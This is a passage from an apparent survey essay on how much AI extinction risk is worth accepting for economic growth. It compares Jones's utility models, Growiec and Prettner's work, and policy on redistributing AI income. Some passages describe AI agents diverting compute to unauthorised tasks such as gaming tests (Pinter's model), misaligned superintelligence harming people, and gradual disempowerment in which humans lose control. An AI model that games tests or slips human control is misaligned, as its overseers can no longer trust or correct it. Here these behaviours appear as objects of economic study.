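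Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. Economists commonly value the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $10 million, which over 40 years comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If g is 10% and h is 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

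How much richer people must become for v to reach 10 depends on the utility curvature γ. Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + ln c when γ is 1 ("log utility"). He sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With log utility, v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, and consumption only has to reach 11/7, or about 1.57, times today's level.

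| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If h is 2%, g/h is only 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ. The planner starts only if the hazard is below 1.67% a year (10%/6). With log utility, a hazard of 1% rather than 2% can therefore mean forty years of AI rather than none, and nobody can measure the hazard that precisely.

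Log utility also has the odd result that a safer AI leads the planner to take *more* total risk, because the planner runs it for much longer. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the planner runs the AI for 940 years under the stopping rule, with a 61% chance of extinction in that time. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.5%, whatever the annual risk.

The model also makes AI look better than it should, because consumption in the model stops growing as soon as the planner switches the AI off. Real economies would keep growing without AI.

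### The highest risk worth taking once

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and turns the choice into a single gamble. If the planner uses the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, consumption grows faster for ever and people may live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If U is total discounted welfare, the AI is worth using when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The risk cutoff is therefore

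δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With γ = 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so an average American already has six sevenths of the utility that infinite wealth could provide. Jones sets the effective discount rate, which is the planner's impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate, at 2%. At that rate, a utility of 7 a year forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350.

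From this we subtract the present value of the shortfall, 1/c, which shrinks as people get richer. This present value is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with 2% growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with 10% growth. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

| Risk cutoff δ* | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
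| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption adds little because it can only remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3. When γ is 3, the ceiling on utility is 6.5, even closer to today's 6. Log utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing", and it is a good reason not to rely on log utility for very large gains.

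Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, affects how much extinction risk is acceptable far more than infinite wealth does. A longer life adds whole years at nearly full utility, while higher consumption only slightly improves years that are already good. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, summarised Jones's point as a trade-off of "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption.

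The effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility that lasts forever worth a third more. For that gain, a person could accept up to a 25% risk of losing everything, since 0.75 × 1.333 = 1. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would still be 26%. Anyone who uses this model to justify a risk of 20% or 30% is therefore relying almost entirely on a forecast of how far medicine will reduce the death rate.

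### Whose extra years count

The high cutoffs also depend on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant. When the death rate falls by half a percentage point, the population then grows half a point faster every year for ever, and the planner counts all the additional people. If people who live to 200 instead have fewer children and the population stays on its old path, the planner's total is the same as it would be without longer lives, because one person who lives 200 years counts the same as two who live 100 years each. The cutoffs at 10% growth then go back to 4.9% and 1.9%.

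If AI doesn't lengthen lives, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious. When Jones cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. This cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the same ceiling on utility, so AI only gets them there sooner, whereas extinction is permanent.

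If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting raises the cutoff instead of lowering it, to about 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI eleven times as valuable. A planner would therefore break even at an extinction risk of ten elevenths, or 91%.

Jones offers an example to show that this result doesn't come from assuming a constant birth rate. In the example, the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and life expectancy doubles. The population eventually doubles too, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. This shows that longer lives can justify a large risk without permanently faster population growth. But 50% is well below 91%, and the population still has to double.

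A different way to defend the high cutoffs is to count only people alive now, who gain from a longer life whatever happens to the birth rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%.

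If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year also lowers the limit, from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much. This calculation assumes constant death rates that match life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years.

Bostrom's calculation is correct given its assumptions, but it leaves out everyone who would be born later, and they are the main reason many people think extinction is worse than other disasters. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that leaving them out is correct, only that this stance might be part of a more plausible view.

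### Is a 10% chance of extinction like losing 10% of people?

In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Total welfare is proportional to the number of people, so both reduce expected welfare by a tenth. Each person's chance of dying is also 10% in both cases. Jones points out that many people would reject this equivalence, which could lead to lower cutoffs.

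Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine the equivalence between individual death and human extinction by calculating how much different people would discount the future. Selfish individuals add their own yearly chance of dying, m, to the yearly chance of human extinction, M, because they don't care which one kills them. But people who care about their whole family line can offset individual deaths by having children. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out and only M remains, because having children can't protect a family from extinction.

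The equivalence also assumes that a population never recovers from a disaster. Suppose 10% of people die, the population stays 10% smaller for fifty years, and then it returns to its old path. At an effective discount rate of 2%, this reduces total welfare by 6.3% if consumption per person is constant, compared with 10% for a 10% chance of extinction. At a rate of 0.5%, the reduction is 2.2%. A planner who expects recovery should therefore consider a 10% chance of extinction between one and a half and five times as bad as the deaths.

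The planner's total may leave out some losses, such as the end of human history and culture. One way to include them is to give extinction a negative value. If extinction counted as a loss of twice the welfare that humanity would have without AI, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. With halved mortality, it would fall from 29% to 17%. The planner would be more cautious in both cases, but halving mortality would still raise the cutoff.

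The equivalence also leaves out fairness. A policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that monstrous, and worse than a gamble in which everyone faced the same odds. The average is the same in both cases, so a gain in life expectancy is not enough to make a risk acceptable.

The "paradox" in Growiec and Prettner's title is that acknowledging a risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. If the annual risk is 1%, humanity can expect to survive another 100 years. At 2%, it can expect only 50, so preventing a one-off disaster saves half as many expected years. This reasoning holds for work that leaves most of the risk in place, but eliminating the risk entirely would still be worth more the larger the risk is.

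### Catastrophes that come later

Growiec and Prettner make their own welfare comparison in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. In Jones's model, the risk is one-time and is over as soon as the planner uses the AI. Growiec and Prettner also consider catastrophes that come long after an AI takeover or build up gradually. If AI doesn't take over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If it does, consumption grows by 30% a year in their main case for as long as humanity survives. They discount at 3% and set γ at 1.5.

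In this case, the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion give 0.28%.) The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. These results are nearly equivalent because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years makes up 0.28% of the value of the future. Losing that for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

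Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI whose goals are good at first but go wrong after fifty years and can't be corrected. If there is also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of this delayed failure. The limit is higher because the fifty good years account for more than three quarters of the discounted future.

In another version, the annual hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Growiec and Prettner summarise the result as "never" developing the AI, although a note to their table makes an exception for hazards extremely close to zero. If the hazard instead rises towards a fixed limit, developing the AI is worthwhile only if that limit is no more than about 0.009% a year, or 1.7% with log utility.

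The effect of patience on how much risk a planner would accept depends on the utility function. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table shows this for log utility, where the tolerated risk rises from 45% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. But for γ = 1.5, their preferred value, the same change in the discount rate lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. This fits Jones's finding that when utility has a ceiling, more concern for the future means more caution.

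It also undermines one of their simplifications. They suggest that if society fears extinction more than the usual calculation allows, a higher discount rate can represent the extra fear. But for an immediate risk with γ = 1.5, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% makes the planner less cautious. A penalty for extinction would represent that fear better.

### When is life no better than death?

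Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% looks far stricter than Jones's results mainly because of where they set the zero point of utility, the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. They set it at 1, which they describe as a subsistence threshold. The results in their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000, apparently in dollars per person per year. If so, they are assuming that life is worth living on anything above one dollar a year.

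That seemingly harmless convention makes life enormously valuable relative to consumption. A year of life becomes worth about 430 years of consumption with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2, whereas Jones's figure is 6. The table shows how the tolerated risk changes if v is 6, with their growth and discount rates unchanged.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's tolerated risk | Value of a year of life it implies | Tolerated risk if v = 6 |
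|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At γ = 1.5, the tolerated risk rises from 0.28% to 16%, and certain extinction would have to be about 63 years away instead of 196. Setting subsistence at $700 a year, or about $2 a day, would give a tolerated risk of roughly 8%. So their claim that a planner would want AI to be "almost" completely safe requires both realistic curvature and a value of life about seventy times the one economists infer for Americans.

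Jones's calibration has the opposite problem. With γ = 2, his formula gives life a value of zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3 at about $11,000. Many people live on less than that, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be no worse off dead. The problem arises because Jones fits a simple curve to one point, the average American, and such a curve can't be right everywhere. It is still a reasonable guide to what Americans would gain by getting richer, because that depends only on the curve above today's level. But for a choice that affects the whole world, it would leave out or misjudge the lives of the poor.

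### What people would pay to be safe

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk completely. They do this only for log utility, which they regard as a lower bound. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction after a hundred years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a failure that kills everyone fifty years later, the planner would give up 25% in the main case and more than 10% in every case they tried.

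These numbers are easier to believe given that the economy grows by 30% a year. Even after giving up 87.5%, people would be back at today's consumption in about seven years and would soon be far richer. No government could spend 87.5% of today's output on safety, and the calculation doesn't imply that one should. It assumes the sacrifice would eliminate the risk, whereas real safety work only reduces it by some uncertain amount.

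Still, this result is less sensitive to v than the tolerated risks are. Lowering v from 11 to 6 reduces the planner's sacrifice only from 87.5% to 80%. Someone who rejects Growiec and Prettner's zero point can therefore still accept their view that eliminating even a small chance of extinction would justify a large sacrifice.

### Evidence on curvature

If AI raises growth to 10% a year but doesn't lengthen lives, the highest extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's model falls from 35% to 4.9% as γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, rises from about 1 to 2. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, his formula gives a cutoff of 10%. That equals the median risk in AI Impacts' latest survey, so whether the risk is worth accepting could depend on which of the commonly used values of γ an economist chooses.

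The largest review of the evidence doesn't narrow that range much. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer people's aversion to risk from how their consumption changes with the returns on saving. Published estimates tend to be too high because large values are more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A γ of 7 would lower Jones's cutoff to 0.3%.

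Irsova and her co-authors point out in a working paper that modellers most often assume a γ of 2.5, 5 or 10, and that these choices don't match the distribution of estimates. A cautious conclusion that depends on γ = 5 may therefore depend on a value chosen out of habit.

These studies may also not measure the right thing. They separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to move consumption from one year to another, but the formulas of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner use γ for both. The most important question here is how much better a year would be at ten or fifty times today's consumption, and no household in the data has faced a choice involving that much consumption. A ceiling on utility is plausible, since people can only eat, travel and own so much, but it is an assumption about a way of living that nobody has experienced.

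Growiec and Prettner note that a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks, will probably make the choice, so the average person's γ may not determine it. They suggest reading the results for γ of 1 or less as a rough picture of such a decision.

### Changing what the planner counts

Some proposed changes to the model concern population, since so much of the tolerated risk comes from counting additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous blog post, argues that AI able to double lifespans would surely affect births too, and lets it raise population growth directly. If AI raises growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises from about 30% in Jones's version to 52%. The cutoff approaches 100% as population growth approaches the discount rate, so a planner who counts every future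 person equally could accept nearly any risk to create more of them.

To avoid this, harsimony gives each additional person less weight than the last. If welfare rises with the logarithm of population, the cutoff is 36%, and with a more sharply curved formula it is 8%. But the 36% depends on setting today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, a zero point chosen for convenience determines the result. If population is instead entered as eight billion, with a discount rate of 3%, doubling population growth would justify less than 2% of additional risk.

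On a more practical level, harsimony worries that society may face this choice more than once. A planner who accepted a 30% risk five times would have only a 17% chance of surviving all five. Jones's cutoff is right for a single, final gamble. If other dangerous systems will follow, the future the planner hopes to gain is worth less than the model assumes, and the cutoff should be lower.

The probability of misalignment also differs from the probability of extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If only half of such systems would kill everyone and the rest would do no harm, a planner with a 4.9% cutoff for extinction risk could accept a 9.8% chance of misalignment.

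But a future in which humanity lost control and consumed ten times as much as today would also count as a success in both models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly argues that a goal stated only as consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. Suppose permanent disempowerment leaves people with half of today's utility, or 3 a year in Jones's γ = 2 case. That outcome is worth 3/0.02 = 150, compared with 325 without AI. If this were the only possible catastrophe, the planner would accept a risk of up to 8.7%, compared with 4.9% for extinction.

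## Adding wages and ownership to the calculation

Jones's 4.9% is the highest extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises everyone's consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. His model assumes that everyone consumes the same amount, and it leaves out jobs. Growiec and Prettner's risk model also follows a single representative person. Korinek and colleagues model wages and unemployment, but they list catastrophic risk and politics among the things they leave out. Jones worked on both kinds of model, so lack of awareness among economists doesn't explain the gap. The gap matters because the extra income might go to a few people while everyone bears the risk of extinction.

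### Two models that come close

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models wages and misalignment together. Firms hire workers and give computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent weighs the firm's expected profit against its own score on that task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, the probability q of an economy-wide loss rises. If the loss occurs, people keep a fraction ρ of their income, so on average they keep 1 − q + ρq of it. If q is 10% and ρ is 0.7, they keep 97% on average.

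Wages help limit misbehaviour. Diversion leaves workers with less useful AI to work with, so their pay falls. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so an agent that cares partly about profit has less reason to divert more. The danger of a common loss weakens this effect because it lowers expected profit but not the agent's score. An economy can therefore settle into either low or high diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because the answers are guesses by the kind of system the economic model describes.

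The model still can't show whether workers and owners would fare differently. Its production function gives workers a fixed share of output, and the common loss takes the same fraction of wages and profits, so workers and owners always gain and lose together. The model also represents the loss as a drop in income rather than as deaths.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) allows for both extinction and a conflict over income. (He is not the Chen who wrote the stress test.) A typical household receives 70% of all consumption. In one example, a leap in AI raises total consumption by half, with a 70% chance that the household's share rises and a 30% chance that it halves. In the bad case, the household consumes 25% less than before. It can't insure itself against this because founders and early investors hold the AI stock that would pay off. The household would rather give up 1%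 of its consumption permanently to block AI, even though the good case is more than twice as likely as the bad one.

AI agents generated most of this paper. In a preface he wrote himself, Andrew Chen says that the proposition behind the example is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The paper gives extinction a utility of zero and every level of consumption a negative utility, so dying counts as an improvement. Without extinction risk, the household in the example would still block AI, but only because its γ is 10. With a γ of 4, which the paper uses elsewhere, the gamble would be worth taking. The example still supports the modest point that people who don't fear extinction can have good reason to oppose AI if they can't own a share of it.

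### Who gets the growth

Neither model gives the acceptable risk of extinction for people whose incomes grow at different rates, but Jones's formula can. With γ = 2 and his other baseline values, welfare with AI is

350 − 1/(c × (0.02 + g))

where c is starting consumption as a multiple of the American average and g is its growth rate. Jones uses the formula only for everyone at once. Applying it to one person at a time, as he does not, assumes that each person discounts the future at the planner's 2%. The table shows the risk cutoffs that result, when consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI.

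| Growth of the person's consumption with AI | Starts at half the average | Starts at the average | Starts at double the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 2% | Refuses even riskless AI | Refuses even riskless AI | Refuses even riskless AI |

Suppose everyone starts at average consumption, and AI then gives a fifth of people 10% growth and the rest 3%. Average welfare is 0.2 × 341.7 + 0.8 × 330 = 332.3, compared with 325 without AI, so the planner's cutoff is 2.2%. If the planner ignored distribution and put only average consumption into the formula, the cutoff would be about 3.5%, because the fast-growing minority soon dominates the average. The planner would then accept over 50% more risk.

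People would also disagree about the planner's 2.2% limit. If the risk is 2%, the planner goes ahead, but 80% of people would vote against doing so. If the risk is 4%, the planner refuses, although the other 20% would still gain from going ahead. The owners and managers of AI companies are likely to be in that minority. Even if they care about their own survival as much as anyone and estimate the risk honestly, they may take a risk that is too high for most people.

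A temporary fall in income can matter as much as slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's example of overnight automation, a worker without capital loses 64% of their income. If someone at the average suffered that fall and their consumption then grew by 10% a year, their cutoff would be only 0.5%. Even if AI carried no risk, they would need growth of 9.2% a year to break even. If their income never recovered, the loss would be as bad for them, by this formula, as a 35% chance of extinction with their prospects otherwise unchanged.

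If AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year, it justifies a risk of only 0.8%, even if everyone shares the gains. So a person who expects little economic benefit from AI has little reason to tolerate any danger from it.

### Why the poor might accept more risk

Someone at half the average would accept a 10% risk in return for 10% growth, about four times the risk that someone at double the average would accept. Jones argues more generally that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, have more to gain from higher consumption and so may be more willing to take risks for it.

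The cutoffs differ mainly because 10% growth adds 33 to the welfare of a person at half the average, compared with 17 for a person at the average. A small part of the difference arises because the formula counts poorer lives as worth less. Without AI, total welfare is 300 at half the average and 325 at the average. The results become unreliable for much poorer people, because the formula assigns no value to life at a seventh of American consumption.

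The poor are also the least certain to share the gains. Most of them own no part of an AI company, and their wages may not keep up. Suppose a person at half the average has some chance of 10% growth and otherwise stays on their old 2% path. If they think that chance is below 22%, they tolerate less risk than someone at double the average who is sure of 10% growth. If being left out instead means their consumption stops growing, they need at least a 60% chance of sharing the gains before they would accept even perfectly safe AI.

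It is therefore a mistake to cite the needs of the world's poor as a reason for taking risks with AI without saying how the money would reach them. The argument can be right, because guaranteed growth of just 2.7% a year would make the poorer person as tolerant of risk as the richer one with 10%. But most poor people own no AI capital, so the gains would have to reach them some other way.

Unequal starting incomes also make sharing the gains more valuable to the planner. Suppose 20% of people start at three times the average and 80% at half the average. If everyone's consumption grows by 10%, the planner's cutoff is 8.3%. If the rich gain 10% and the rest gain 3%, the cutoff falls to 2.9%. It falls to 0.4% if the rest gain nothing.

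### Spreading the gains

Once wages matter less, who benefits will by default depend on ownership. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give American coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for public shareholdings. They expect AI ownership to be more concentrated than ownership of other capital, because training a leading model is so expensive and the developer can then copy it onto any available hardware.

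A person with average pay and no capital receives a fraction of average income equal to the labour share, which is 60% today but would be only 5% if the labour share fell that far. Growiec and colleagues argue that after transformative AI, the scarcest thing in the economy will be the hardware that runs AI, such as chips and robots, and that its owners will eventually receive nearly all income. They conclude that lasting redistribution has to come from that income. They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone some capital, or a universal basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. The link to capital income matters because a fixed payment worth 20% of average income would be worth less than 4% after ten years of 18% growth, and its recipients' consumption wouldn't grow at all.

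Taxes on wages can't do the job, because there would be too little left to tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes from Korinek and Lockwood a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but under 5% when it receives 95%. The paper favours taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers, and calls for research on taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

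Capital taxes slow growth, because investors save less when they keep less of the return. In Korinek and Suh's model, owners earn 0.40 a year on each unit of capital after depreciation, and the fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. A 30% tax would cut their return to 0.28 and growth to (0.28 − 0.04)/2 = 12%. The revenue would give everyone about 0.55 a year at first. Including wages, a worker without capital would then have 1.05, which is below the old wage of 1.40, but their income would pass that level after a little over four years.

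In Jones's formula, slower growth lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk much less than exclusion from the gains does. For a person whose consumption grows as fast as the economy, cutting growth from 18% to 12% lowers the cutoff only from 5.8% to 5.2%, while a person who gets nothing extra has a cutoff of zero. In the earlier example of a fast-growing fifth and a slow-growing majority, raising the majority's growth from 3% to 5% would increase the planner's cutoff from 2.2% to 3.4%, even if it cut the minority's growth from 10% to 8%. This makes redistribution look attractive, but it is limited as a safety measure because sharing the gains raises the level of risk people would accept without making the AI any safer.

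*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that sceptics also object to taxing AI in particular, arguing that taxes on robots and automation are hard to define, administer and justify. A government would have to decide, for example, whether a spreadsheet with an AI feature counts as AI. Taxing all capital income avoids this problem, but the tax then also falls on machines that make workers more productive. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a special tax on AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. If so, the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which about 13% of the labour force leaves cognitive work by 2030, would easily meet that condition.

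Public ownership can spread the gains without an annual tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reviews several options, including sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a country's citizens, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay tax in shares. A public stake grows with the companies, but a government that relies on AI dividends to pay its citizens would lose money by ordering a dangerous system to stop.

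### Taxes and transfers before full automation

If AI's effects are smaller, existing institutions can do more. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a case in which American GDP is about 16% higher after 30 years and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth. They apply that group's average federal tax rate, 25.9%, to the extra income and estimate that, without any change in the law, federal debt would end up lower by 49% of GDP. The government would have more room to spend, but the other four fifths would benefit only if it spent more on them.

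A government could expand benefits for people on low incomes, or free services for everyone, such as preschool and care for older people. Dynan and colleagues suggest that universal services might win more votes and carry less stigma. For people who lose their jobs, they discuss unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining. American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That may not be long enough for someone who has to learn a new occupation, but extending the payments weakens the incentive to look for work. Some critics say that retraining may not work, and that special help for people whom AI displaces is unfair to everyone else without a job.

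Retraining also has a limit that its supporters may overlook. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whom AI replaces, those it makes more productive and those in final production. While firms are adopting AI, pay falls for the first group and rises for the second. In the model, the ratio between these two wages depends on the technology, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining therefore helps those who move into the better-paid group but doesn't narrow the gap for those who can't.

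None of these policies will happen automatically. Dynan and colleagues point out that in the United States, expansions of health coverage and tax credits reduced inequality, whereas the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025 increased it. The poorest countries also cannot tax AI capital that foreigners own and keep abroad. Growiec and colleagues remark that whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI makes no difference to inequality within a country. Their survey assumes that AI is aligned with human goals. If AI systems controlled the income themselves, a government might have nobody to tax.

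On the other hand, fast growth makes crude redistribution effective. In Andrew Chen's most dramatic example, total consumption rises tenfold, but the household's share falls so far that its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would raise the household to 3.5 times its original consumption, even though the government wastes 27% of the revenue. The calculation leaves out extinction and doesn't depend on the faulty proposition, but it assumes that the government can still collect the tax, and wants to, after the owners become enormously richer than everyone else.

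### What consumption leaves out

Some benefits of AI would not appear in consumption statistics. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home, and GDP doesn't count most of it either. A free AI tutor or legal adviser may be worth a great deal to someone who could never afford a human one. If such services are worth as much as a permanent 20% rise in consumption, a person at the average whose measured consumption still grows by only 2% a year would have a cutoff of 1.3% rather than zero. This could matter most for the poor, who would get the services even if they owned nothing.

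A low price can also hide the loss of something valuable. Keyun Ruan argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of a digital service may approach zero while its benefit remains immense, but that AI can also shape the wants it satisfies. Heavy use of a free companion or entertainment service is therefore poor evidence that the service improves people's lives.

Ruan lists what paid work gives people besides wages: structure for their time, identity, social connection, status, skills and a sense of contributing. Losing these can be enough to decide the calculation. If a person at the average would give up a quarter of their consumption to keep them, then by Jones's formula, losing them permanently would exactly cancel the benefit of 10% growth and lower the person's cutoff from 4.9% to zero. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that safety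 researchers neglect this kind of harm and that support for displaced workers should aim at meaningful work, which cash payments alone don't provide.

Many people dislike their jobs, however, and would gladly take the money and the free time. Dynan and her co-authors mention a benign future in which higher earnings let workers choose more leisure. Losing a job when everyone else still has one is probably worse than living in a society where few people need one. Evidence about today's unemployed may therefore exaggerate the harm of a world without work, but is a better guide to the transition, when some people lose their jobs years before others.

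That evidence includes research, reviewed by Dynan and colleagues, in which Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that men who lose long-held jobs have a much higher death rate in the following year, and that some of the effect is still visible two decades later. Longer lives were the main reason for the high cutoffs in Jones's model, and shorter lives count just as heavily. A permanent rise in a person's death rate from 1% to 1.1% a year would cancel nearly all of the gain from 10% growth. The actual effect fades, and medical advances from AI might more than offset it, but those advances might reach other people before the workers who lose their jobs.

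Status is harder for growth to provide, because a person can gain rank only if someone else loses it. If one person's consumption grows by 3% a year while the average grows by 10%, after ten years that person consumes 34% more, but their consumption relative to the average has fallen by about half. They can afford more goods but may be unable to outbid others for a house in a good location. How much this matters depends on how much people judge their lives by comparison with others, and neither Jones's formula nor the wage models includes such comparisons.

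Political standing may be the most important omission, because the other gains could depend on it. Workers have bargaining power because employers need them and they can strike. People who live on transfers must rely on their votes and the goodwill of whoever controls the payments. Dynan and her co-authors report the worry that greater inequality gives some people disproportionate political power, which those people could use to reduce the transfers. Shares are somewhat safer than promised payments, but a government can dilute or confiscate them too. People who want a secure claim on AI's income therefore have a reason to obtain it while employers and governments still need their work.

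## How automation and growth change the risk itself

People may lose more than income when employers and governments stop needing their work. Automation and growth can themselves raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, but Jones asks how much growth would justify a given risk, and Growiec and Prettner mostly do the same. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 5% if AI makes the economy grow by 5% a year, and 8% if it makes the economy grow by 10%. An assessor who combines the gains from 10% growth with a risk estimate from experts who assumed 5% growth would understate the risk by three percentage points.

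Automation may increase existential risk by removing the reasons institutions have for looking after people, while growth may reduce it by making people rich enough to insist on safety.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. They claim that economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so most firms have to sell things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which is partly why they introduced public schooling and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot.

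AI weakens this dependence. If AI systems produce most of the output, a government can live on taxes on AI profits. If they also do the surveillance and the fighting, it has less reason to fear a mutiny or an uprising. Deliberate pressure also becomes less effective, since a strike doesn't hurt an employer who can manage without the strikers. All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Each firm or ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse lose ground to those that don't. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI harder to do without.

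Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. If people's consumption grew by 3% a year in an economy growing by 18% a year, after thirty years they would consume 2.4 times as much, but their share of GDP would have fallen from 70% to about 1%. Despite their higher living standards, almost none of the economy's activity would depend on what people wanted. If that loss of influence were permanent, both claims about AI would be true.

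The argument assumes that institutions serve people *because* they need them. Its main evidence is "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, so their governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil and stayed one after oil made it rich, so strong institutions can apparently survive when the state gets a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to pay income tax, run the hospitals and serve in the army. Oil can replace taxpayers, but advanced AI could also replace officials and soldiers. Neither Norway nor the oil dictatorships can show what a state would do if it needed none of these people.

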